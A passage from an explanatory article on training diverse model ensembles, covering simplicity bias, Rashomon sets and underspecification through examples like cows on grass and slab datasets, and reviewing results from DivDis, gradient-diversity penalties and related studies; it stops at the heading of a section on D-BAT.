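# Simplicity bias, the Rashomon set and underspecification as reasons for training diverse ensembles

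## What diverse-hypothesis training is, and the three reasons given for it

Diverse-hypothesis training is a family of machine-learning methods that train several models to fit the same labelled examples while pushing them to give different answers on other inputs. Where the models disagree, the training examples do not determine the answer, but a person or a small amount of extra data can. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues call these "diversification methods" in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023).

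In ordinary training, a developer collects inputs with labels, such as photographs marked "cow" or "camel", and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its average error on those examples is small. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), where "risk" means expected error and "empirical" means measured on the examples at hand. The developer then checks the model on held-out examples, which come from the same source but were not used in training. The finished model represents one function from inputs to labels, which the literature calls a hypothesis.

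### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The field's standard example, the cow on a beach, comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). The researchers gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-tagging service. It tagged a cow in a pasture as "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five tags for one picture of cows on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal. The researchers then measured the effect with wildlife cameras, which stay in one place and so photograph every animal against the same background. A classifier trained on images from ten locations misidentified 19% of animals in new images from those locations and 41% in images from nine other locations, although all the cameras were in the same region, with much the same species.

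*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses pictures of cows and camels as a thought experiment. Most training pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a network can keep its training error low by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses a version in which cows always stand on grass and camels always on sand. In the first version, a few cows stand on sand, so a classifier that recognises the animal makes fewer training errors than one that recognises the background, and the data weakly favour it. In the second, both classifiers score 100% on the training pictures and on any number of held-out pictures from the same source.

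| Picture | In the training data? | Animal classifier | Background classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | Yes | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | No | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | No | camel | cow |

The animal is the intended feature, the property the labelers had in mind. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the labels in the training data but not elsewhere. When a spurious feature predicts every training label, as it does here, researchers call this complete correlation. A cow in the desert is out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning an input drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Lee and colleagues also give a medical example. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain. It is then less accurate on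 the untreated patients it is meant for.

More data of the same kind does not help. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* that a model with infinite training data could reach the best possible score on the training distribution and still rely entirely on spurious features. If every picture labelled "cow" shows a green landscape and no other picture does, the labels fit equally well if "cow" means a green landscape.

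The model still outputs some label for a cow in the desert. Which label it outputs depends on the inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning algorithm prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. The network's architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and any earlier training on other data all contribute to it. Every learning algorithm needs an inductive bias, because the training examples alone don't determine the labels of new inputs. But if the bias favours the wrong feature, the model can mislabel those inputs.

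### Diversify, then choose

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis, after its two stages, and the scheme fits the rest of the family well enough. The diversification stage trains several hypotheses and adds to the training objective a diversity loss, a term that penalises them for being alike. In the general form that Benoit and colleagues give, the algorithm looks for K hypotheses h₁, …, h_K that minimise

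Σᵢ L(hᵢ) + α × (the average of A(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs)

Here L(hᵢ) is the error of hypothesis hᵢ on the labelled data, A measures how much two hypotheses agree on a separate set of unlabelled pictures, and α sets how much weight disagreement gets relative to accuracy.

Suppose h₁ has become the background classifier. On cows on grass and camels on sand, h₂ cannot differ from h₁ without getting training labels wrong. On a cow in the desert, it can differ without getting any training label wrong, as the animal classifier does. The unlabelled pictures therefore have to include some of the combinations that the training set lacks. Teney and colleagues do not use such pictures. Their diversity loss compares the models' input gradients at the training examples. These gradients measure how strongly each model's output responds to small changes in each part of its input, and the loss penalises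 two models that respond to the same parts.

In the disambiguation stage, someone chooses one hypothesis using information that the training set did not contain. Lee and colleagues mostly ask for labels on the unlabelled inputs where the hypotheses disagree most. A person can also look at heat maps showing which region of a picture influences each model's answer. For the cows, Lee and colleagues need only one label, because a picture of a cow in the desert, labelled "cow", eliminates the background classifier.

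One label is enough because there are only two candidates. Four functions of animal and background actually fit the training pictures, since each of the two missing combinations could take either label. One of the four outputs "cow" whenever the picture contains a cow or grass, so it would also classify the cow in the desert correctly. How much a label narrows the choice therefore depends on which hypotheses the diversification stage produced. If the animal classifier is not among them, no number of labels can recover it, which is why Benoit and colleagues regard diversification as the more critical stage.

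Teney and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that diversification needs no extra information until a handful of candidates remain. Good OOD performance always requires information beyond labelled examples from a single distribution, and many other methods need it during training, for every example. The method of Arjovsky and colleagues, for instance, needs the pictures sorted by origin. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the difference shows that the background is spurious. Under complete correlation, the figure is 100% in both countries, so the comparison doesn't help.

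### The difference from an ensemble

Training several models is an old idea. A plain ensemble consists of models that developers train separately, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters, or the order of the data. At the end they average the predictions so that individual errors cancel. If each of K models has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the average has error variance

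ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/K

Averaging ten models cuts the variance to a tenth if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but the average is no better than a single member if their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). For example, ten classifiers that rely on the background all label the cow in the desert "camel", and so does their average.

Teney and colleagues look for predictive patterns that a learning algorithm normally misses, and they keep one model at the end. They say explicitly that their paper is not about ensembles. Averaging the models can even undo the benefit of a successful search. If half the models classify by the animal and half by the background, their average prediction for the cow in the desert is an even split.

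An even split among the models can still be useful as a warning. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) present D-BAT, which trains models one after another, each to disagree with the earlier ones on out-of-distribution data. They treat an averaged prediction that is spread evenly across the classes as a sign of high uncertainty. They let the user either average the models or, given some labels from the new setting, pick one. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) push several versions of a model apart but still combine their predictions. Searching for different hypotheses and averaging models have different aims, but some methods combine the two.

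### Three reasons

A diversity loss costs effort, and authors justify it in three ways.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, use "simplicity bias" for the tendency of standard training procedures to find simple models. The usual procedure is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps, each computed on a random batch of examples. In their experiments, networks could rely on the simplest predictive feature alone and ignore complex ones that predicted the labels equally well. If "mostly green" is a simpler feature than the shape of a cow, ordinary training produces a model that classifies by background, and a second run with a new random seed does the same. The claim is about the learning algorithm, and Teney and colleagues add that the bias is not inherent to neural networks, because one can construct networks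 by hand that lack it.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as all the models in a chosen class whose error on a data set is within a small margin of the best. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give incompatible accounts of the same crimes. Membership depends on the model class, the data set and the margin, but not on training, so both cow classifiers belong to the set even if no algorithm would ever find one of them. A class of models that register only a picture's average colour, however, contains no animal classifier. If 5% of the training pictures break the pattern, the animal classifier gets none wrong and the background classifier gets 5% wrong, so the background classifier is in the set with a margin of five percentage points but not with a margin of one.

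*Underspecification.* D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. This causes harm when those models behave differently in use. The pipeline consists of the data, preprocessing, model class, optimiser and validation (Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues, 2026, *Same Error, Different Function*). For example, a team might train the same network twice, changing only the seed, and score 100% both times, then later find that only one copy recognises cows in the desert. If the team had only used the network on cows in pastures and camels in deserts, nobody would have noticed a difference. A claim of underspecification is therefore about both the pipeline and how people use its models.

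Simplicity bias and underspecification seem to conflict. Extreme simplicity bias leads every run to the same feature, whereas D'Amour and colleagues report pipelines in which changing only the seed leads to different shortcuts. Both can be true, on different tasks or for different features of one task, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### How authors combine them

Papers seldom separate the three reasons, and *Diversify and Disambiguate* cites all of them. Lee and colleagues first call *datasets* underspecified, citing D'Amour and colleagues, who define the term for pipelines. The paper then attributes the failures of ordinary training and plain ensembles to simplicity bias, and later describes its own sets of near-optimal hypotheses as an extension of Rashomon sets. Papers also differ in what they mean by "underspecification". *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) reserves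 the term for data that contain too little information and treats the randomness of training as another source of differing models, whereas D'Amour and colleagues use sensitivity to the random seed to detect underspecification.

This looseness affects what an experiment can support. Shamsi and colleagues work on test-time adaptation, in which a finished model adjusts itself to new, unlabelled inputs by making its own predictions more confident. They ran an existing adaptation method five times on blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The quantity the method minimises ended between 0.241 and 0.249 every time, while accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Five runs are few, but this is a clear case of underspecification. Shamsi and colleagues also offer one of their diversity terms as a remedy for simplicity bias, but the spread in accuracy is not evidence of that bias, since an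 extreme simplicity bias would make the runs alike.

Cortesi and colleagues suggest viewing the Rashomon set as a region of models that fit the data, with inductive bias determining which of those models training produces. They tested one source of bias, the optimiser, on networks that forecast how much share prices will fluctuate. The networks in each pair started with identical parameters and trained on the data in the same order, but used different optimisers. Their predictions differed by 5 to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. Financial series are very noisy, and plain linear models did about as well as the networks, so these figures can't be used to estimate how much the choice of optimiser would change an image classifier's predictions.

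If the reasons are separate claims, they can fail separately. Suppose simplicity bias did not exist and ordinary retraining returned the animal classifier about as often as the background classifier. The ambiguity would still be worth exposing, but a plain ensemble might expose it without any diversity loss. Or suppose only one hypothesis fitted the labels. Then, as Lee and colleagues concede about DivDis, training would not produce a diverse set. We should therefore ask of each of the three reasons whether the methods would still have a point, and whether they would still work, if it were false.

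## Simplicity bias: networks that use only the simplest predictive feature

Simplicity bias is hard to test for on photographs, because nobody can list every feature that predicts "cow" or say exactly how complex each one is. Shah and colleagues built data sets for which they knew every predictive feature and its complexity. Results on these data sets are the strongest evidence that networks can ignore complex features altogether.

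### Features made of slabs

Shah and colleagues use synthetic data sets in which each input is a list of numbers and each position in the list (a coordinate) is one feature. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of points where its answer switches from one class to the other. They define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature.

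The simplest feature is a linear coordinate. Its value lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one cut at zero separates the classes. In a k-slab coordinate, the classes occupy k alternating bands, or slabs, and separating them takes k − 1 cuts. With three slabs, one class occupies the middle slab and the other occupies the two outer slabs.

One data set combines a linear coordinate with 49 five-slab coordinates. Another combines a five-slab coordinate with 49 seven-slab ones, so even its simplest feature is not linear. In both data sets, each coordinate predicts every label by itself. A network that used all fifty coordinates would be more robust than one that used a single coordinate, because an adversary would have to alter many of them to change its answer.

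### Shuffling one feature at a time

To find out which features a trained network uses, the researchers shuffle one of them. They replace its value in each test example with the value from another example drawn at random, and leave the rest unchanged. The shuffled feature then carries no information about the label. The network depended on that feature if its accuracy drops to chance, and did not use it if its outputs stay the same.

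The table gives the results as AUC, a score for how well the network's outputs separate the two classes (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

| Training data | Simplest feature | AUC, simplest feature shuffled | AUC, all complex features shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear and many 5-slab coordinates | Linear coordinate | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab and many 7-slab coordinates | 5-slab coordinate | 0.50 | 1.00 |
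| Digit joined to a photograph | Digit | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

Shuffling 49 of the 50 coordinates didn't change the networks' predictions and hardly changed their raw scores, so a network stays about as confident when 49 features contradict the one it uses. Raising the number of complex features to 249 had no effect. But when the researchers deleted the simple coordinate and trained on the same number of examples, the networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so they had enough data to learn them.

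The last row of the table comes from images that each join a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection to a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) on 50,000 such pairs, and all four relied wholly on the digit. Two other pairings of digits and objects gave the same result. When GoogLeNet trains on the photographs alone, it tells cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy. The digit was therefore also a slightly better feature for this network, a problem that the slab data don't have.

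On the slab data, the researchers also changed the optimiser, the activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input), the scale of the starting weights and the usual precautions against overfitting. None of these changes made the networks use the complex features.

### Why training stops at the simple feature

Shah and colleagues prove a version of this result for a small network. The label y is +1 or −1. The linear coordinate x₁ equals y. The 3-slab coordinate x₂ is 0 when y = −1, and either +1 or −1, with equal probability, when y = +1. The other d − 2 coordinates are noise. The network has one hidden layer of k units:

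f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ)

The output weights vⱼ are fixed at ±1/√k, and training adjusts the wᵢⱼ, which start near zero. Given enough examples, a constant number of gradient steps brings the test error close to zero with high probability, and leaves weights of these sizes:

- on the linear coordinate, |w₁ⱼ| ≈ 2/√k
- on the 3-slab coordinate, |w₂ⱼ| is at most of the order of 1/(√(dk) · log d)

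The slab weight stays near its initial size, while the linear weight grows to roughly √d times the slab weight. With d = 10,000 coordinates, the ratio is about 100, ignoring logarithms.

The shape of the data explains much of the difference. The linear coordinate always has the sign of the label, so every example pushes its weight in the same direction. Examples with x₂ = +1 and x₂ = −1 have the same label, so they push the slab weight in opposite directions and nearly cancel. Meanwhile, the linear weights are solving the task. For a positive example, about half of the k units are active and each adds (1/√k)(2/√k) = 2/k, so the output is about 1. The theorem's loss function is zero for any correct output of size at least 1, so almost no error is left to train the slab weights.

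The general form of this effect is called gradient starvation, which Pezeshki and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a cause of simplicity bias. In ordinary classification, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive if the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. The example's gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at m = 0 but only 0.0067 at m = 5. If a network learns to recognise grass and reaches a margin of 5 on every training picture of a cow, the gradients from those pictures become about 75 times smaller than they were at the start, and the network has to learn the animal's shape from these small gradients. The gradients never reach zero, so starvation by itself predicts that the network will learn the complex feature very late, rather than never.

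Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, find the conditions for gradient starvation hard to interpret and prove a different result, for networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer. It covers any data set whose features are independent given the label and in which a single threshold can separate the classes on exactly one coordinate. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the hidden units collapse to just two distinct units, and both depend only on that coordinate.

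One condition of the theorem weakens it as evidence about simplicity. The two classes must be at least 2 apart on the linear coordinate but at most 1 apart on the others. The simple feature therefore also has the widest gap, so the theorem doesn't show which property matters. Shah and colleagues report that their own result holds when the linear coordinate has a much narrower gap than the others.

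### A worse feature can win

Under complete correlation, the training data give no reason to prefer either feature. Shah and colleagues also tested data in which the linear feature was less predictive. They moved 10% of the examples on the linear coordinate into a narrow band around zero where the classes overlap. A classifier that uses only this coordinate gets half of those examples right by chance, so its accuracy can't exceed 95%. The other 49 coordinates had seven slabs each and still predicted every label.

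The researchers trained six fully connected networks on 40,000 examples, trying 180 combinations of training settings for each and keeping the best. All six still relied on the noisy linear coordinate and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which is higher than the linear coordinate alone allows, so the networks had evidently memorised many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning a slab.

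Gradient starvation would explain this. The linear coordinate is enough to classify 36,000 of the 40,000 examples correctly, and only the remaining 4,000 or so continue to produce large gradients. A large enough network can fit those individually.

This case most closely matches the version of the cow problem in which a few cows stand on sand, where the data favour the animal classifier but training still returns the background classifier. A slab classifier would score about five percentage points higher on held-out data than the linear classifier, so this isn't a case of underspecification, and the linear classifier would fall outside a Rashomon set with a margin of one point. Simplicity bias is therefore a reason to look for further hypotheses even where the other two reasons don't apply. The developer, however, sees only a score of 95% and has no sign that 100% is possible.

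### What counts as simple

Counting linear pieces works as a measure of simplicity for slabs, but nobody can count the pieces needed to recognize a cow. Researchers have proposed several other measures, which don't always give the same result.

*Low rank.* Morwani and colleagues look for a small number of directions in the input space that determine the network's output. Write P for the projection onto those directions and P⊥ for the projection onto everything else. The network is biased in their sense if

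f(P x⁽¹⁾ + P⊥ x⁽²⁾) ≈ f(x⁽¹⁾)

for any two inputs, and if a second model can still classify accurately from P⊥x alone. The first condition means that swapping in the rest of another input changes nothing, and the second that the ignored part was useful. But a network that used one seven-slab coordinate and ignored the linear one would also meet both conditions, because any single coordinate is one-dimensional. The definition detects narrow dependence, whether or not the feature is simple. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applies a related idea to the weights. Its method trains a network, finds the strongest directions in its weights and trains again with those directions blocked. This was enough to make networks learn more diverse features in a case of extreme simplicity bias.

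Simplicity can be defined as low frequency, meaning that a function's output changes slowly as its input changes. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) applies this to images by comparing a network's sensitivity to gradual variation with its sensitivity to fine detail. Texture counts as complex under this definition because it is fine detail, but Shah and colleagues class texture and colour as simple and shape as complex. Even closely related measures can give different results. Chang and colleagues smoothed an image model's activation functions in steps, which should make the model's functions simpler. Their ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity rose from 1.59 to 2.42, but an older measure, based on how much the output varies along a path between two images, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32.

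*Short description.* The complexity of a function can also be measured as the length of the shortest program that computes it. No procedure can compute this length for every function, so Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) estimate it from learning speed in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They add up the extra prediction error, in bits, that a network makes before it has learned a feature, so a feature that takes few examples to learn has a short description.

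Hermann and Lampinen, whose work Shah and colleagues discuss, found that training makes a network rely more on useful features that can already be partly decoded from the untrained network.

The last two notions make simplicity depend on the learner as well as the feature, and there is evidence that it does. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tested several kinds of model on separating the same pairs of image classes. The order of difficulty differed between models, and the distance between the average images of two classes explained only about 6% of the variation in difficulty. These notions risk being circular, because if "simple" just means "quickly learned", networks learn simple features first by definition. Marty and colleagues avoid this by measuring each of two features separately, on data where nothing else predicts the label,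 and then predicting which one a network will use when both are present.

The strength of a feature's signal also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, an optimiser that learns features more evenly, on handwritten digits with an added spurious pixel. SGD performed better than Muon when the pixel was faint but worse when it was bright. A single linear cut can classify images by the pixel at any brightness, so the number of linear pieces can't explain the switch. "Simplest feature" is therefore a loose name for whichever feature a given network learns most easily, and that is hard to predict outside constructed data.

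### Natural images and large models

All the cases of extreme bias so far come from data that researchers constructed. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold more widely.

The closest match in natural data comes from cancer diagnosis. In *Anatomy of a failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect tumours in prostate tissue. They imaged the same tissue sections twice, once in infrared, with ten channels that register the tissue's chemistry, and once in ordinary colour after staining them with the dye pathologists use. Networks trained on the infrared images classified 76.4% of images from new patients correctly, compared with 83.9% for networks trained on the stained images. The infrared images contained enough information to close most of this gap, because when the researchers used another network to convert them into artificial stained images,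 classifiers trained on these reached 83.2%.

The infrared networks had hardly used the structure of the tissue. Oh and colleagues averaged each image into a single spectrum, removing all spatial detail, and trained new networks. Accuracy fell by less than 0.5% on the infrared images but by more than 20% on the stained images. This resembles the case of the noisy linear coordinate. The spectrum alone is enough to fit 82.6% of the training examples, and the networks rely on it although the structure would give better predictions.

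The cases differ, though, because the spectrum is a real sign of disease, so the networks were relying on too little information rather than on a spurious feature. They also learned some spatial detail, which raised their training accuracy by about 5% but didn't help with new patients. Simplicity bias is the researchers' hypothesis about the cause, and the evidence for it is indirect. For instance, when they trained networks on one infrared channel at a time, the networks responded less to fine detail the more useful the channel's spectral signal was.

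Two other studies find weaker forms of the bias in natural images. Morwani and colleagues report that one-hidden-layer networks depend on only a few input directions in Imagenette, a small set of everyday photographs, and in Waterbirds, where the background often matches the type of bird. Bell and Sagun trained models to estimate age from photographs of faces, with equal numbers from each racial group. A single model trained on all the groups had a larger accuracy gap between them than separate models trained on each group. They attribute this to a bias towards whichever group is easier to learn, which is a preference for easier examples rather than simpler features.

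For large models, the evidence concerns a preference for simple patterns, not exclusive reliance on them. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites findings that deep transformers, the architecture behind current language models, typically learn interactions among few inputs before interactions among many. This order doesn't imply that they learn only the simpler interactions. Chang and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images, and found that its transformer version responds more to coarse variation, relative to fine detail, than the older convolutional versions do. They didn't test whether it ignores a feature that predicts the label.

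Pretraining could weaken the bias, because a pretrained network may already represent the complex feature. Shah and colleagues tested this on a small scale by taking a network that already used seven-slab coordinates, adding a linear coordinate to the data, and training the network further. It then used both kinds of coordinate. When they blended its starting weights with an equal or larger share of random weights, the network used only the linear coordinate after training.

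### When the preference helps

Simplicity bias is also a leading explanation of why neural networks generalize. A large network can fit even random labels, so many of the functions it can represent fit the training data but fail on new data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that simplicity bias steers networks away from these functions. The number of functions with a description length of K bits grows as 2^K, but the probability that a network represents any particular one falls in proportion to 2^(−K), so the complex functions don't outweigh the simple ones despite being far more numerous. The paper also warns that a network with too strong a bias would struggle to find complex functions when a task needs them.

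This explanation rests on an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the classical theorems are about the whole class of models an algorithm can choose from. If that class is simple enough, a model's error on the training data is a good guide to its error on new data. No such theorem links the simplicity of an individual model to good predictions. The classical theorems also assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so they wouldn't cover a cow on a beach anyway.

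Whether the simplicity bias helps therefore depends on the task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this on more than 20 data sets by using an algorithm to design a new activation function for each. For image classification, the new functions were hardly better than the standard ones and often very similar to them. For tables of data, numerical prediction and arithmetic puzzles, the new functions made networks more accurate by letting them learn more complex solutions.

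They also tried ten-class versions of the digit-and-photograph collages above. A standard network relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph predicted the label. With a specially learned activation function, the same kind of network shifted towards the photograph. The bias thus depends on the network's design and is not an inevitable effect of gradient descent, even though Shah and colleagues had found no difference among four standard activation functions. But to find this function, the researchers used validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, which a developer doesn't have when the features are completely correlated. After long enough training, the networks also returned to relying mainly on simple features.

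Strengthening simplicity bias can improve performance on unfamiliar data. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of CLIP on photographs from wildlife cameras and tested them on out-of-distribution images. Strengthening the bias with a slightly smoother activation function raised one version's score from 27.5 to 30.9 (out of 100), but lowered a smaller version's from 27.4 to 27.0. The transformer version did best on average with a weaker bias. Smoother functions also tended to make the models easier to fool with deliberately altered images.

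Marty and colleagues offer a rule for when the bias helps and when it harms. They treat a network as if it were choosing the hypothesis that compresses the training labels best. The total cost of a hypothesis is L + N × D, where L is its description length in bits, N is the number of training examples and D is the number of bits per example that its imperfect predictions waste. With little data, L dominates and the simple feature wins. The network switches to the complex one when N exceeds

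(L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

If the complex feature takes 10,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch to it comes at 100,000 examples. The researchers tested the rule on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The images were partly artificial, and each feature was cleanly separate from the others, which is rarely true of photographs.

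When colour was the shortcut, more data led the networks to switch from colour to the shape of the digit. More data had the opposite effect when the shortcut was a large set of watermarks that a network had to memorise. Simplicity bias kept the networks using the digit while data were scarce, but they moved to the less reliable watermarks once there were enough examples to learn them.

The rule also fits the noisy linear coordinate. Ambiguous labels on 10% of the examples add 0.1 bits per example on average, or 4,000 bits over 40,000 examples. Using that coordinate still takes fewer bits in total if a seven-slab feature takes over 4,000 more bits to learn, though Shah and colleagues did not measure this difference.

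Under complete correlation, neither feature wastes any bits on the training data. The denominator is then zero, and the network never switches to the complex feature, however many images of cows on grass it sees. Ordinary training therefore finds the intended feature if it is the simpler one, but if it is the complex one, something else, such as a diversity loss, has to push the network towards it.

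## Two methods designed to overcome simplicity bias

Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty (2021) and Pagliardini and colleagues' D-BAT (2022) are designed to supply that push. Both groups cite Shah and colleagues' experiments as motivation and test their methods on variants of the digit-and-photograph images.

### Moving away from the simplest solution

Teney and colleagues argue that if ordinary training returns the simplest function that fits the labels, any set of solutions that spreads out from that function must include more complex ones. A developer can therefore find more complex solutions by training models to differ from one another, without knowing which complex features exist or measuring complexity.

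The argument guarantees that a different model will be more complex, but not that it will be useful. If the default model responds to grass, a different model might respond to another patch of grass, or draw a needlessly complicated boundary using the same patch. Teney and colleagues rule out the complicated boundary by assuming that a model which relies on a feature also uses the simplest boundary for it, which they think Shah and colleagues' experiments support. The argument doesn't rule out a model that responds to another patch of grass, and this turned out to be a problem in practice.

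### Penalising similar gradients

Each model gᵢ takes an input h, which is either the raw pixels or the output of a pretrained network that all the models share. The gradient ∇gᵢ(h) lists how fast the model's top score changes as each number in h changes. Training minimises

Σᵢ R(gᵢ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ)

where R is the ordinary training error, hₖ is the k-th training example and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The dot product multiplies two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when both models respond to the same things.

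Suppose an input consists of two numbers, the greenness of the landscape and the shape of the animal. Two background classifiers both have the gradient (1, 0), so the dot product of their gradients is 1. A background classifier and an animal classifier have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the dot product is 0. If two models both mix the features, with gradients (0.7, 0.7), the dot product is 0.98. The penalty therefore favours models that each rely on a different feature.

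The penalty applies only at training examples, where all the models have to give the same answers anyway. It affects other inputs because of a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a known point by a straight line:

gᵢ(h) ≈ gᵢ(hₖ) + (h − hₖ) · ∇gᵢ(hₖ)

Training makes the first term match the label, so it is the same for every model. The second term differs between models if their gradients differ, and it grows with the distance from the training example. If we move a cow from grass to sand, greenness falls by 1 and shape stays the same, so the background classifier's score falls by 1 and the animal classifier's score doesn't change. However, the approximation is only reliable close to the training data, and a cow on a beach may be far from any training picture.

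Comparing the models' weights instead would be easier but wouldn't work, because renumbering a network's hidden units changes its weights without changing its function. Teney and colleagues first trained the models one after another, but on images containing a handwritten digit, each new model relied on a different pixel of the same digit. They got better results by training all the models at once and applying the penalty to every pair.

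### Collages of four pictures

Their main test uses collages of four small grey pictures: a handwritten digit from MNIST, a photographed house-number digit from SVHN, a pullover or coat from Fashion-MNIST, and a car or truck from CIFAR-10. In the 51,200 training collages, each picture predicts the label by itself. In each of the four test sets, only one of the pictures predicts the label and the other three are random. A model that scores well above 50% on a test set must be using the picture that predicts the label in that set.

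The models are small networks that take pixels directly as input. The table gives the percent accuracy of the best model in each collection. For the upper bound, Teney and colleagues trained the same network on collages in which only the block in question predicted the label.

| Collection | MNIST digit | House number | Garment | Vehicle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 models, different seeds | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 62.7 |
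| 8 penalised models | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 73.7 |
| 96 penalised models | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 78.5 |
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 | 83.9 |

All 32 models that differed only in their seed used the MNIST digit alone. With the penalty, every collection of 32 contained models that used each of the four blocks. Because the best model differs from column to column, no single model reached the averages in the last column. In the collections of 32, for example, the model that did best on house numbers scored 79.3% there but only 51.0% on the MNIST test.

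The hardest block, the vehicles, needs the most models. The best of eight models closed about a third of the gap between chance and the upper bound, and the best of 96 closed a little under two thirds. More models seem to help because a large share of them still rely on the easier blocks. Teney and colleagues have no rule for choosing the number of models and cannot guarantee that the collection will include a good one. With too few models, one model may combine intended and spurious features, and with too many, several models may each learn a different part of the intended feature.

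### Photographs, and an oracle to choose the model

Teney and colleagues also tested the method on photographs of six activities (the BAR data set). The training pictures of climbing, for example, show people on rock, while the test pictures show them on ice. Nothing in the training data determines whether the labels refer to the activity or the place. They trained 64 small classifiers on the output of a network whose weights were frozen. The penalty raised the accuracy of the best classifier from 64.9% to 67.1%, and the average of all 64 from 62.0% to 64.4%.

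The higher average is surprising, since pushing models apart might be expected to produce as many worse models as better ones. Teney and colleagues' explanation is that models can only move from the simplest solution towards more complex ones, which happen to be better on this data set. They insist that this isn't a general benefit, and Chang and colleagues found that the best strength of simplicity bias varies between out-of-distribution tasks.

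Two older penalties that don't compare models did nearly as well. One discourages large gradients and the other large output scores, and the best model under each reached 67.0%. The best model's gain is therefore weak evidence that diversity itself helps. The diversity penalty had a clearer advantage when all 64 models' predictions were averaged, with 66.1% against 64.5% and 65.2% for the older penalties.

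The third data set, PACS, contains seven kinds of object in four styles: paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Models train on three styles and are tested on the fourth. Averaged over the four test styles, the best model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%. The gain was largest on cartoons (78.7% to 81.1%), and there was none on photographs.

In all of these experiments the researchers used an oracle to pick the best model. They scored every model on the test set and reported the highest score, which a developer without test labels couldn't do. They also used test accuracy to choose the penalty's weight λ for the photographs of activities. They argue that finding a good candidate and recognising it are separate problems, so the oracle's score shows what a perfect selection method would achieve. They used the same oracle for the unpenalised collections.

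Even with equal treatment, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because an oracle gains more from a more varied collection. If the accuracies of 64 models follow a bell curve, the best one lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. A penalty that raised the standard deviation from one percentage point to two would then raise the oracle's score by about 2.3 points even if the average stayed the same. The rise in the collection's average accuracy (2.4 points on the activities and 0.9 on PACS) is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the oracle's choice. Teney and colleagues also used the model the oracle had picked for paintings to detect horses and people in a different set of photographs. Its AUC was 79.7 out of 100, compared with 74.6 for the best unpenalised model, so the oracle had not just picked a model that happened to suit one test set.

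### D-BAT: contradicting the first model

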